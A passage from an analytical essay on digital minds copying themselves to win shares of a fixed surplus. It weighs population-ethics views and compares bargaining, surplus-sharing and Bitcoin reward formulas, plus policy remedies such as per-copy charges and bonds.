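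Parfit's *Mere Addition Paradox* makes it hard to defend the view that the two rich minds are obviously better. With s = 1, the two originals have a welfare of 6.40 each. If 598 other minds also existed, supported by money from elsewhere and with a welfare of 0.50 each, this would seem no worse, because they would be glad to be alive and would harm nobody. If everyone's welfare then became 0.69, the originals would lose 11.4 between them, the others would gain more than 115, and everyone would be equal, which looks like an improvement. This is also the outcome of the copying race. If the first step made nothing worse and the second made things better, the 600 instances can't be worse than the original two.

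In the actual race, no outside money pays for the copies. This doesn't remove the paradox, which is about how good the outcomes are, not how they come about. One can avoid the paradox by rejecting one of its steps, and the average view and critical-level views with a high enough level both reject the first. Greaves reports several proofs that no theory can satisfy all of a set of principles that each seem compelling, so accepting any theory means giving up at least one of them.

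### Too many copies even on the total view

Parfit doubted that anyone could produce the greatest total happiness by creating a vast population of people with lives barely worth living. Each person needs considerable resources just to reach the zero point, and those resources add no happiness to the total. In the copying example with s = 1, the first unit of each instance's income only brings it to the zero point.

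Total welfare for n instances is n × ln(1,200/n). It is greatest at about 441 instances, which receive 2.72 each. Two lineages produce more instances than that, and a larger number of lineages produces many more.

| Lineages | Total welfare with no copying | Instances after the race | Total welfare after the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.8 | 600 | 416 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 900 | 259 |
| 10 | 47.9 | 1,080 | 114 |
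| 20 | 81.9 | 1,140 | 58 |

With 17 or more lineages, total welfare is lower after the race than if nobody had copied. If every instance decides for itself whether to copy, each ends up with an income of 1, and total welfare is zero.

These results assume that an instance's life is neutral when its income just covers its running cost. If instances enjoyed life even at that income, the best number would be higher. With s = 3, it would be about 147, still far more than two. Someone who holds the total view should therefore usually want some copying, but also has a reason to end the race before the lineages would stop on their own.

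### Do copiers show that they prefer many poor copies?

Hanson does not think falling income is bad from the copiers' point of view. He argues that their choice to copy themselves shows they prefer many poorer copies to one richer copy, just as parents prefer having children to the richer, more leisurely life they could have without them.

This inference is reasonable when a mind copies itself freely and pays for the copies out of its own wealth. But Ada is responding to Ben, so her choice shows only that another copy is profitable, given what he is doing. If Ada and Ben liked having copies, they would make more. If each valued every instance's existence as much as 0.5 in money, each lineage would run 600 instances, and every instance would receive 1, just enough to keep running.

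The original's choice also doesn't settle whether the copy has a good life. Ada is unusually well placed to judge, since the copy starts out with her memories and tastes. But the copy may have to start from scratch, as the copy of Hanson's lawyer does, and an original who profits from the copy has a motive to be optimistic about its life. A company or state that decides to make copies may lack a parent's sympathy for them. Partly for this reason, Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives.

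Some of the losers never copied at all. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes Hanson as saying that, in his market, someone who limits their copying might turn "an initial nest egg into fabulous wealth". He also expects uploads to increase total wealth, which would make it possible to compensate people whose wages fall. But under a head-count rule, those who hold back lose out, and because the surplus is fixed, there is no new wealth to compensate them. The copiers' preference for copying is no evidence that the others accept the loss.

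### Consent that someone has arranged

All 600 instances might say they are glad to exist, but this is less reassuring if somebody chose or designed them to say so. Hanson mentions lenders who seek out willing minds, but also harsher methods. Experimenters could use the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, on an upload, and start again from the same point until something made it willing. He doesn't advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would supply enough willing minds without it.

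Bostrom and Shulman think that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But they don't think consent is always enough protection. Someone may have engineered it, or employers' demand for compliant workers may lead one unusually compliant mind to copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They propose creating minds that are likely to approve of having been created, and not creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. The second condition requires some way to detect misery other than asking the minds themselves.

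If a developer built a mind that really enjoyed living on few resources, s in the welfare formula would fall from 3 to 1, and the 600 instances would have a total welfare of 416. If the mind only said it enjoyed such a life, s would still be 3 and the total would be −243. An outsider who relied on what the instances said could not tell these cases apart.

A copy's wish to go on living doesn't settle whether its life is good either. People sometimes keep going for the sake of others while finding their own lives bad. But evolution gave humans a strong attachment to life, and few of us think this makes our gladness to be alive worthless as evidence. Bostrom and Shulman accept that designing an AI to have particular motives is not generally wrong. How far to trust an instance's report probably depends on whether its makers were trying to give it a good life or only to get it to agree.

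If welfare is getting what one wants, a mind designed to want very little can be well off on very little, and there is less difference between enjoying a life that uses few resources and being willing to live one. That difference remains in full if welfare is a matter of how life feels.

### Is a second identical life worth as much as the first?

So far, Ada's 300 instances have counted as 300 lives. But what if they all have exactly the same thoughts and feelings?

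Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason not to do it. The universe may also be infinite, in which case it almost certainly contains every possible human brain state. If duplicates added no experience, nothing anyone did could then cause pain or pleasure that didn't already exist somewhere. Bostrom and Shulman accordingly hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal.

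Zuboff (1990) takes the opposite side in *One Self*. In the paper's thought experiment, surgeons swap your body with a duplicate's, one small piece at a time. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have switched. Zuboff concludes that one person had both bodies all along and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies to an argument of this kind by saying that each brain still has its own experience at every moment, whoever the person is.

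If Zuboff's side is right and the instances in each lineage stay identical, the race leaves only two streams of experience, each with the welfare of an instance whose income is 2. With s = 1, total welfare falls from 12.8 to 1.4, so copying is a large loss even on the total view.

One could also accept that there are 300 experiences but deny that they are worth 300 times as much as one. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* imagines 100 identical simulations of our world whose operators are running out of money. They can keep one simulation for certain, or take a 1 per cent chance of saving all 100 and otherwise lose them all. The expected number of survivors is one either way, but the writer would choose the certain survivor and guesses that most people would too. This suggests that the other 99 add little. One commenter replies that indifference between the two options would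 seem more reasonable if 50 more copies were sure to survive elsewhere. The preference for the certain survivor may therefore come mostly from not wanting to lose the last copy.

The physicist Adrian Kent, quoted in *Lorenzo's Shortform*, uses the term *replication futility* for the stronger claim that once a life is part of the universe, running it again leaves the total value unchanged.

In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, MacAskill defends an intermediate position. On his view, each additional near-duplicate adds less value, and the total they can add approaches a limit, but two identical minds in bliss are still much better than one. He is responding to a problem the paper calls the Monoculture Recommendation. Many theories imply that the best use of a fixed amount of resources is to fill the world with replicas of a few kinds of being, which many people find almost as unattractive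 as the Repugnant Conclusion.

Such a discount would probably make little difference in Ada and Ben's case. With s = 1, copying increases the total as long as each lineage's 300 instances count for more than about nine different lives. Forethought expects the discount to matter mainly when millions of near-duplicates already exist. It could matter a great deal in the future Hanson thinks possible, in which billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads fill almost every job.

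Working copies would also soon diverge, because they would have different clients and colleagues. Hanson even expects members of a million-copy family to try harder than most people to be different. Copies that exist only to be counted would lack these reasons to diverge, and giving them all the same inputs might be the cheapest way to run them. The discount would then fall most heavily on the copies made only for the contest.

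Anyone who discounts duplicates must also decide whether the millionth copy of a mind in pain matters less than the first. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torture could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

### Spending that benefits nobody

Some of the money is wasted whichever of these views is right. Suppose the rule counts every instance that occupies a running computer, including paused ones that experience nothing. Ada and Ben each run one conscious instance and keep 299 paused ones, which cost 1 each. Each lineage still receives 600, but 299 of that goes to the paused instances, leaving the conscious one 301 to live on. There are still two lives, and both are worse off, so total and average welfare fall and nobody gains. Paused instances would probably cost less than active ones, but the lineages would then keep more of them.

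If a lineage buys computers and leaves them switched off in case its rival starts copying, those computers are a loss because they support nobody, unless the lineage later uses them for something else.

Defensive copying, as when Ben makes copies to win back the share Ada took, is harder to classify. If the copies feel nothing, or have lives not worth living, the copying is a loss on every view. If they enjoy their lives, the total view may count that as a benefit, even though Ben made them only to keep up with Ada.

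Copying can be a loss on every view even when each copy has a life worth living. With s = 1, every instance after about the 441st reduces the others' welfare by more than it enjoys itself, so adding it lowers both total and average welfare and makes existing instances poorer. This is true of about 159 of the 600 instances in the race between two lineages, and about 639 of the 1,080 with ten lineages.

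## Which formulas for dividing a surplus reward copying?

The rule in the race pays every instance equally, so the lineages make copies that leave everyone worse off. Another rule might not reward copying. Economists and mathematicians have proposed many formulas for dividing a joint gain, and we can test each by asking whether a lineage's total payout rises when it adds a copy that contributes nothing to the surplus. If the payout rises by more than the copy costs to run, the lineage has a reason to make the copy.

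### Nash bargaining among instances

The best-known formula comes from the mathematician John Nash. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, each measured from that party's disagreement point. If Ada and Ben take 700 and 500 of the 1,200, the product is 350,000. If they take 600 each, it is 360,000, the largest possible.

Suppose Ada now runs a second instance, which joins the talks as a party of its own. The product has three terms and is largest when each party gains 400, so Ada's lineage collects 800. With k instances against a single Ben, it collects the fraction

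k/(k + 1)

of the surplus. This is the head-count rule again, and the race ends where it did before, with 300 instances in each lineage.

The result depends on the copy having a veto. In Nash's model, nothing happens unless every party agrees. If Ada and Ben could sign a contract without the copy, the copy would have nothing to bargain with, and the formula would apply only to the two of them. But Ada may be able to give her copy a veto, for instance by giving it half of a password the business needs to run.

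In real negotiations, some parties get more than an equal share. Economists model this by giving each party a weight and raising its gain to that power before multiplying the gains together. With a weight of 2 for Ada and 1 for Ben, the product is largest when Ada gets 800, which is what two Adas together got under the unweighted formula. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the weighted solutions are precisely those that come from replicating the parties and then applying the unweighted formula. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) calls the weight a player's "clout" and extends the result to larger groups, where a player with a clout of 5 counts as five copies of that player.

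A lineage that can add parties at will can therefore choose its own weight. The obvious remedy is to fix the lineage's weight and divide it among the instances. If Ada's weight stays at 1 and her two instances have half each, each instance receives 300 and Ben still receives 600.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used weights of this kind in 1972 for a different problem, in which a bargainer doesn't know which of several types of opponent it faces. Each type's weight depends on its probability, so splitting one type into two identical ones, each half as likely, leaves the solution unchanged, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains in outlining their work. Probabilities must add up to 1, so describing the same opponent twice adds no weight. Lineages have no such natural total, so someone has to set Ada's weight at 1 and keep it there.

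Changing the formula but not the list of parties may do little to discourage copying. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the parties gains in proportion to the most that each could hope for. If Ada's two instances must always take equal portions, each can hope for at most 600, while Ben can hope for 1,200. The three then receive 300, 300 and 600, so Ada's lineage gains nothing by copying. But according to *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, this protection disappears if the members of a party can divide its payoff as they like. Either of Ada's instances could then hope for the whole 1,200, so each of the three parties receives 400 and Ada's lineage again gets 800.

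### What happens when a group bargains as one?

In 1977 Harsanyi described what economists call the joint-bargaining paradox. Three parties who must all agree on how to share 1,200 receive 400 each. If two of them join forces and bargain as one party, the pair receives 600, or 300 each. People usually form unions and cartels to become stronger, but these two each end up with 100 less. *Bargaining and membership*, by Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, recounts Chae and Heidhues's explanation that the merger turns several "rights to talk" into one and so benefits the outsider. Copying does the reverse, because a party that becomes two gains a second right to talk.

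The paradox doesn't arise in every negotiation. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues treat a group as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a group never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where nothing is possible without everyone's agreement, but can benefit them in other situations.

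Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses an economy of three people, two of whom can produce 2.5 together without the third. These two raise their expected payoffs from about 1.22 to 1.25 each by joining forces. If they have private information and can't rely on each other to reveal it, they can produce only 2 without the third, and joining forces lowers their payoffs from about 1.135 to 1.125.

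A formula that treats each group as one party is attractive for digital minds because a lineage gains nothing by growing. Sethi and Yoo reach the same result in *Group bargaining* by modelling the negotiation itself. When two groups bargain over a fixed surplus, neither group's total depends on its size. Each group's total does depend on how large a majority it needs to ratify a deal, because a group that is harder to satisfy gets more. Under such a procedure, Ada would gain nothing by adding instances, but she might gain by requiring nearly all of them to approve.

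#### Members who leave

Group formulas work only if members stay in their groups. The payoffs in Vidal-Puga's three-person economy come from the *Owen value*, which first divides the total among the groups, treating each as a single party, and then divides each group's part among its members. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga let each member decide whether to stay in the group or bargain alone.

Suppose Ada's lineage has four instances, Ben has one, and the deal needs everyone's consent. The Owen value gives each lineage 600, so each of Ada's instances gets 150. If one of Ada's instances leaves the lineage, it becomes a third party and receives 400. The three it left behind share 400, so they have a reason to leave too.

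| Instances that have left | Each leaver receives | Each instance still in the group receives | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 150 | 600 |
| 1 | 400 | 133 | 800 |
| 2 | 300 | 150 | 900 |
| 4 | 240 | – | 960 |

Once all four instances are on their own, they hold four fifths of the surplus, as they would under a head count. The lineage doesn't need a plan to reach this point, because each instance gains as soon as it leaves. A rule that gives each lineage one share must therefore prevent a lineage's instances from registering as separate parties. If an instance's consent isn't necessary and it adds nothing to any group, the Owen value gives it zero whether or not it leaves.

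#### Restoring the right to talk

Vidal-Puga tried to remove the paradox by letting members keep their rights to talk when they join a group. In his model, each group picks a member at random to propose a deal, and the other members vote on it. If every group approves its own proposal, one proposal is chosen, with probability proportional to its group's size, and goes to the other groups for acceptance. A rejection may lead to another round of talks or, with some probability, exclude the group that made the proposal.

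In this procedure, even a member who contributes nothing raises their group's share. Suppose Ada and Ben can produce 1,200 together, and Ada brings a partner who adds nothing. Ben's payoff falls from 600 to 400, while Ada receives 700 and her partner 100. Vidal-Puga compares this to someone who has to check with a spouse before agreeing, since the other side must then convince two people. In a later paper with the same title, Vidal-Puga (2012) shows that groups in this procedure divide the gains as though each had a weight equal to its size. With k instances of Ada, her lineage would again receive k/(k + 1) of the gains.

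Removing the penalty for merging therefore brings back the reward for copying. Members of a group do better on their own if its size doesn't count, but a lineage gains by copying itself if size counts in full. Weights that the parties can combine and divide but not create avoid both problems. Two lineages with a weight of 1 each would have 2 after a merger, while Ada and her copies would still have 1 between them.

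#### Between one share per lineage and one per instance

In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) start from general requirements, such as consistency, and derive a family of formulas in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a power α, which can be zero or any positive number. Every group counts the same when α = 0, and every member counts the same when α = 1. Values between 0 and 1 give a range of compromises between these two rules.

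When two lineages divide the surplus in proportion to their bargaining power, the formula is Tullock's contest formula with instances in place of spending, so it has the same solution. Each lineage runs 300 × α instances, provided that this is at least one and α isn't too large.

| Power (α) | Instances in each lineage | Spent on instances | Surplus used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
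| 1/4 | 75 | 150 | 12.5% |
| 1/2 | 150 | 300 | 25% |
| 1 | 300 | 600 | 50% |

The waste falls smoothly as α falls, so even a partial discount for size would help. But a lower α also increases the gain from passing off one lineage as several. With α = 0, Ada can double her weight by registering a single copy as an unrelated newcomer.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, depends on what the parties can produce, whereas the formulas so far depend on who takes part in the talks. It gives each party the amount by which it raises the group's output when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. If the business needs both Ada and Ben, whoever joins second adds the whole 1,200, so they get 600 each.

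An extra instance of Ada may raise, lower or leave unchanged her lineage's total, depending on how it fits into the work.

| How the work depends on Ada's two instances | Ada's lineage | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| It needs the original and Ben, and the copy can't replace either | 600 | 600 |
| It needs Ben and either of Ada's instances | 400 | 800 |
| It needs Ben and both of Ada's instances | 800 | 400 |
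| Any one instance, Ada's or Ben's, can do it alone | 800 | 400 |

In the second row, the business needs only one Ada, so Ben adds the whole 1,200 unless he arrives before both of her instances, which happens in a third of the orders. His average is therefore 800. Copying has made each Ada easy to replace, while Ben is still essential. With nine instances, her lineage would receive only 120. The Shapley value therefore discourages idle copies in the kind of joint business that Ada and Ben started with.

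Ada can defeat this if she controls how her instances work. She might train one to keep the accounts and the other to hold the only key to them, so that Ben needs both. That puts her in the third row, with 800, although two Adas now do what one did before. Each instance is indeed indispensable, but the formula doesn't account for Ada having arranged it.

In the fourth row, Ada and Ben create no surplus by agreeing, since either could produce everything alone. The case is similar when a buyer pays for data and two sellers hold the same records. Each seller would get 600, but a seller who appeared under two names would get 800 in total.

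### Formulas that withstand copying

In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020), Han, Wooldridge and colleagues study situations of this last kind in general. A game is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a party adds less to a large group than to any smaller group within it. They also assume that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy. A formula is replication-robust if a party cannot increase the total it receives by making such copies, however many it makes.

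The Shapley value provably fails this test. Each copy raises the party's total or leaves it the same, and the first copy brings the largest gain. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches what the party could produce alone.

The Banzhaf value, a formula that political scientists use to measure voting power, does better. It pays each party its average contribution to all the groups that the others could form, counting every group equally, as if each of the others tossed a coin to decide whether to be present. If any one party can produce the full 1,200 alone, Ada contributes only when nobody else is there. With one instance, she has a one-in-two chance of being alone, so she gets 600. With two instances, each has a one-in-four chance and gets 300, so her total is still 600. With three, each has a one-in-eight chance and gets 150, so her total falls to 450.

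| Ada's instances | Ada's total, Shapley | Ada's total, Banzhaf | Ben's payment, Banzhaf | Left unpaid, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 2 | 800 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 900 | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| 4 | 960 | 300 | 75 | 825 |

Han and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Under the Banzhaf value, a party's first copy does not change its total, further copies never raise it, and the total eventually approaches zero.

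The results differ because the formulas give different weights to small groups. In one of their examples, a party adds 3 when it is alone, 2 on average when one other party is present and 1 when two are. The Shapley value weights these three figures equally, so the party gets 2. After the party copies itself once, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the combined share of the party and its copy rises to 7/3. A second copy would raise the combined share to 2.5. The Banzhaf value starts with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which also give the party 2. The first copy changes neither the weights nor the combined share, but a second would reduce each weight by a quarter and the combined share to 1.5.

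When returns diminish, a party is most useful to small groups, so it gains by copying itself if this shifts importance towards them. Han and colleagues show that a formula of this family is replication-robust if and only if, for every size, copying never raises the total importance of all groups up to that size.

They mention two other formulas that meet the condition. *Leave-one-out* pays each party what the full group would lose without it. A single copy reduces the copier's payment to zero, since the group would lose nothing if either instance left. But when Ada and Ben can each do the whole job, leave-one-out pays them nothing even if neither has copied. The *Robust Shapley value* gives less weight to small groups. In the example from the table, it would pay Ada's lineage 600 with one instance, 400 with two and 300 with three.

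#### The money left over

The Shapley value always pays out the full amount, but the Banzhaf value doesn't. When Ada runs two instances, the Banzhaf value leaves 300 of the 1,200 unpaid. If she and Ben divided that 300 in proportion to what each had already received, her lineage would finish with 800, the same as under the Shapley value. In this example, the two results would match for any number of copies. The Banzhaf value resists copying here only because it leaves money unpaid, and that money must go to someone outside the contest.

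A buyer of data can keep the leftover. Ada and Ben have no such buyer, though they could agree to give the leftover to a charity. Ada could still threaten Ben by offering not to make a second instance in return for something from him. The instance would cost her 1 and him 300, so she would gain nothing by actually making it.

#### A test with real data

Han and colleagues tested the formulas on a simulated data market. A buyer wants a classification model, the sellers pool their data to train it, and the buyer pays according to its accuracy. One dishonest seller offers the same data under several names.

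In one task, a neural network predicted the type of forest on a piece of land from ten measurements, such as elevation. Five honest sellers and one dishonest seller held 1,000 examples each. Another task used small photographs from 20 categories, and three honest sellers held 2,000 each. A third used images from 100 narrow categories, and the researchers varied how much the sellers' collections overlapped. In one version, every seller had images from all 100 categories, and in another, each honest seller had 20 categories to itself.

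As the dishonest seller added names, its share under the Shapley value rose in every setting. Copying did not increase its share under the Banzhaf value or the Robust Shapley value, as the theorems predict. Leave-one-out gave erratic results because it compares only two models and training is partly random. The tests also supported the two assumptions, since extra data added less as the pool grew and duplicate data added almost nothing to a pool that already contained it. The tests are evidence about the formulas but not about how traders would behave, because the researchers decided how many copies to make.

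Exact copies are the easy case, but a seller could add a little noise to each copy, and working copies of Ada would diverge anyway. Han and colleagues show that if a near-copy never adds more than a small amount ε to a group that already contains another near-copy, disguising the copies brings the lineage at most ε extra per instance. If each instance costs 1 to run, the gain from disguise alone can't cover that cost when ε = 0.5, but it might when ε = 2.

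All these formulas require someone to know what every possible group could produce. With 600 instances, the number of groups has 181 digits. In one problem about where to place facilities, calculating the Shapley value directly took 0.3 seconds for 10 players and more than nine minutes for 20. A method that used the structure of the problem took 0.2 seconds for 100 players. A real economy might not have such a structure, and the parties would have reasons to misreport what they could do without one another.

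### Splitting, merging and the proportional rule

Bitcoin, a digital currency without a central bookkeeper, has to divide money among accounts whose owners are unknown. Its *miners* are computers that race to solve a puzzle by making huge numbers of guesses. The winner adds the next block of transactions to the public record and collects a reward. A miner with 10 per cent of the computing power wins about 10 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is proportional to its power.

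Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, ask whether any other rule would do as well. They list these conditions:

- No miner's reward is negative.
- The rule pays out the whole reward.
- The reward depends on a miner's computing power and not on its name.
- A miner can't gain by splitting its power among several accounts. The computing literature calls this sybil-proof, and *split-proof* is a plainer word for it.
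- Miners can't all gain by pooling their power and sharing the proceeds in proportion to what each put in.

They prove that the proportional rule is the only one that meets all five if miners care only about their average reward. Two examples show how other rules fail. One divides the reward in proportion to the square of each account's power, and the other in proportion to the square root of that power. Suppose Ada and Ben each have 4 units of power and the reward is 1,200.

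| Rule | Ada's reward with one account of 4 units | Ada's reward with four accounts of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 600 | 600 |
| Squares | 600 | 240 |
| Square roots | 600 | 800 |

Ada gains by splitting under the square-root rule but loses by splitting under the squares rule. Under the squares rule, however, four separate miners with 1 unit each could raise their combined reward from 240 to 600 by merging. Only the proportional rule gives miners no reason to split or merge.

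The theorem shows a weakness in using Chae and Moulin's compromise formulas to discourage copying. When α is below 1, as in the square-root rule (α = 1/2), these formulas give large groups less per member than small ones. If nobody can check which instances belong to which lineage, a lineage can avoid this reduction by registering its instances as separate groups. If every instance is registered separately, the surplus is again divided by head count. The formulas therefore need a reliable register of lineages to discourage copying.

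#### Paying out less than the whole reward

More rules are possible if the full reward doesn't have to be paid out. Chen and colleagues show that a rule may then pay out a fraction of the reward and divide that in proportion to power, as long as the fraction never falls when total power rises. For example, a lone miner collects the whole payout, so if the payout rose as power fell, the miner could gain by switching machines off. The theorem's definition of split-proof also rules out such gains.

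Someone who wants fewer copies would want to reward idle machines, which Bitcoin's designers did not. Suppose a rule pays out the fraction 2/K of the surplus, where K is the total number of instances, and divides the payout equally among them. If Ada and Ben have one instance each, they receive 600 apiece. If Ada makes a copy, the payout falls to 800 and her two instances receive 533 in total, so she loses 67. Ben loses more, because his share falls to 267, and 400 of the surplus is left unpaid. Neither lineage would want to copy first, but if one did, the other would gain by copying too.

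#### When miners dislike risk

A small miner might wait twenty years for its first reward, so most miners prefer a steady income and join pools that share their winnings. Chen and colleagues prove that if miners dislike risk, no rule that pays anything can treat miners alike, stay within its budget and prevent both splitting and pooling. The proof applies when the rule sets each miner's chance of winning. If the system instead divided each reward into exact fractions, the proportional rule would again meet every condition. Likewise, if lineages receive guaranteed shares of a surplus, their dislike of risk gives them no reason to pool.

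Bitcoin's proportional rule is a choice, and a very good one judged by the five conditions. A currency could instead collect many solutions to an easier puzzle, use them to estimate each account's computing power, and apply almost any formula to the estimates.

### Why a split-proof rule doesn't stop the spending

Under a split-proof rule, a miner can't gain by dividing the computing power it already has, but it may still gain by acquiring more. Mining is therefore the same contest as copying under a head count, except that miners add machines instead of instances. Two equal miners would again use up half the reward.

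Anyone with suitable hardware can mine, so the case of many competitors applies. For this case, the model predicts that miners with ordinary costs barely break even and only those with unusually cheap electricity or machines make a lasting profit. If the price of bitcoin doubles, the reward is worth twice as much and the miners run twice as many machines. More efficient chips don't reduce total spending, just as cheaper copies don't. According to *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2022), criticism of Bitcoin's energy use and carbon footprint has created a need for other designs.

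The expense of mining helps protect the record, because a forger would need more computing power than the honest miners to rewrite it. Making a copy only to claim a share provides no such protection.

The head-count rule can be split-proof and still lead to a race, because it rewards adding instances even though it doesn't reward splitting them up. If Ada divides her 300 instances among several registered lineages, her total stays the same, but adding a 301st would bring her more money. To keep the race from using up the surplus, a formula must divide it according to something whose total neither copying nor spending can raise.

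#### Shares that rest on a fixed stock

The main alternative to Bitcoin's design, *proof of stake*, comes closer to this. A participant's chance of adding the next block depends on how many coins it owns. Karakostas and colleagues note that producing a block then costs almost nothing beyond processing the transactions.

Coins are for sale, so a participant can still buy a larger share. Suppose 1,200 coins exist and Ada and Ben own half each. If Ada wants three quarters of them, she must buy 300 from Ben, who gets her money. If she wants three quarters of the computing power instead, she can buy new machines. Building and powering them uses up real resources, and Ben gets nothing. Shares can therefore be sold without causing waste, provided that buyers can only take over existing claims and not create new ones.

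For digital minds, the number of instances clearly fails this test, and so does the amount of computing a lineage owns. The number of lineages is better, because Ada can't raise it by copying herself. But someone could still scan another brain or train another AI, and the prospect of an extra share would help pay for it. A fixed set of claims that lineages could trade but not add to would pass, however many minds there were. But a mind created later would have no claim unless someone gave or sold it one.

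#### The price of a fixed share

If participants cannot raise their share, they also have no reason to work for it. Karakostas and colleagues examine rewards that depend only on the power or stake a participant holds. Such rewards give participants no reason to depart from the rules when running costs are negligible, but if the costs are significant, a participant may do better to stop taking part, because it saves the expense and still collects the reward.

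Ada and Ben would face a milder version of this problem. Suppose each is guaranteed half of what the business earns after the fixed costs, and Ada could run another copy that adds 1.5 to the surplus and costs her 1. Together they would be 0.5 better off, but Ada would receive only 0.75 of the extra income, so she wouldn't make the copy. If the business first reimbursed her for the 1 and then split the remaining 0.5, she would gain 0.25 and make it. But somebody would have to verify that the new copy was adding 1.5. If Ada could claim the reimbursement for an idle copy, she and Ben would again have a reason to spend their common income on copies that produce nothing.

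## Which rules on copying would stop the race, and at what price?

Ada and Ben each ran 300 instances because each new copy brought in more than it cost. A government could stop new copies from bringing in a share, make them more expensive, or require permission for them.

### One share for each lineage

If each lineage receives 600 whatever its size, neither has a reason to copy itself just to claim a larger share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for votes, under which anyone who copied themselves would have to share their voting power with the copies. If Ada had one vote and made one copy, each would have half a vote.

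Under that rule, an instance shares only with the copies it makes itself. Dividing the lineage's total equally among all its members can restart the race. Suppose Ada's lineage has split into two branches with different aims, and its 600 is divided equally among its instances. Each branch can take money from the other by multiplying. They end up with 150 instances each and spend 300 between them. If Ben's lineage splits in the same way, total spending is back to 600 and the fixed shares have saved nothing. If each instance can divide only its own portion, a branch can't reduce the other's portion by multiplying.

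A government might still want to pay part of the surplus per head, so that every mind gets something. If a fraction λ of the surplus goes to lineages in fixed shares, they race only for the rest and use up

(1 − λ) × (m − 1)/m

of the whole. With λ = 0.9, Ada and Ben run 30 instances each and use up 5 per cent. Ten lineages would use up 9 per cent. Each of Ada and Ben's 60 instances still receives 2 from the per-head part, as in the full race.

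### A charge on copies

Suppose the whole surplus still goes out per head, and Ada and Ben have one instance each. A second Ada would raise her income from 600 to 800, so she would only break even if the copy cost her 200 in all. In general, when every lineage has one instance, a second brings its lineage

2V/(m + 1) − V/m = V × (m − 1)/(m × (m + 1)).

No lineage gains by making a second instance once the full price of an instance reaches this amount. The amount is 200 for two lineages, 180 for four and about 98 for ten. Running an instance costs 1, so a charge of 199 is enough to stop Ada and Ben, though smaller charges also help.

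| Charge on each copy | Full price of a copy | Instances in all | Spent on running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 2 | 300 | 300 |
| 9 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 49 | 50 | 12 | 12 |
| 199 | 200 | 2 | 2 |

With a charge of 9 per copy, the two lineages still pay 582, almost as much as before, but only 60 of that buys electricity and hardware. The other 522 is the charge on 58 copies, and whoever collects it can spend it on something else. If Ada's charges go to Ben and Ben's to Ada, each pays 261, receives 261 and ends up with 570, compared with 300 after the unrestricted race. The charge is therefore a transfer, although it would turn into waste if people spent money competing for the proceeds.

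How well the charge deters copying depends on how the money is refunded. If Ada and Ben split the charges evenly, she would get back half of each payment, so the charge would have to be 18 to deter her as much as 9 did. If the state paid the money out per head, each copy would bring in a refund of nearly its whole charge, and the race would go on almost unchanged.

Hanson proposed a tax on uploads and copies in 1994. He thought that if voters forced politicians to act, it would be better to tax copying than to ban it, and to give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He was thinking of copies made to work, and he wanted the tax to raise money. But a tax high enough to stop the race completely would raise none.

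Hanson's version makes most sense when only one side can copy. Without a charge, the lineage that shared 1,200 with three humans ran 57 instances and left the humans 60 in total. With a charge of 15 on each copy, it does best to run 12. The humans then receive 240 from their own shares and 165 in charges, or 135 each, while the instances have about 65 each after all costs. Hanson admits in a footnote that, counted per copy, this is a tax on the poor paid to the relatively rich. In this example, though, the copies are also better off than the 57 were, because fewer of them share the total. He also warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads could be unwise, because he thinks the best way to keep the peace with them is to integrate them fully into society.

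A flat charge also blocks some useful copies. Suppose Ada has enough clients for several more instances, each of which would bill 5 and cost 1 to run, and Ben stays at one instance. With a charge of 199 per copy, she makes a second instance, because it costs her 200 in total and brings in 205, of which 200 comes from the surplus. A third would bring in only 100 from the surplus, so she doesn't make it, even though it would add 4 to the world's output. To avoid this, the government could charge what each copy takes from Ben, which is 200 for the second instance, 100 for the third and 60 for the fourth. Ada would then make only the copies whose work covered their running cost, as she would with a fixed share. But the government would have to know the size of the surplus and how many instances everyone has, and raise the charge whenever the surplus grew.

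### Paying for a new mind in advance

Shulman and Bostrom also mention requiring prospective parents to post a bond, before creating offspring, large enough to meet the offspring's needs. This suits a welfare system that pays according to need. In the earlier basic-income example, a digital mind cost 50 a year to run, which a bond of 1,000 invested at 5 per cent would cover indefinitely. Another million instances would then add nothing to the state's bill, because their makers would have put up 1 billion for them.

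A bond does much less to deter copying if every instance receives an equal share whether it needs one or not. At 5 per cent interest, paying 20 in advance is equivalent to paying 1 a year, and each of Ada's copies brings in 2. She would keep copying, and would borrow the 20 if she didn't have it.

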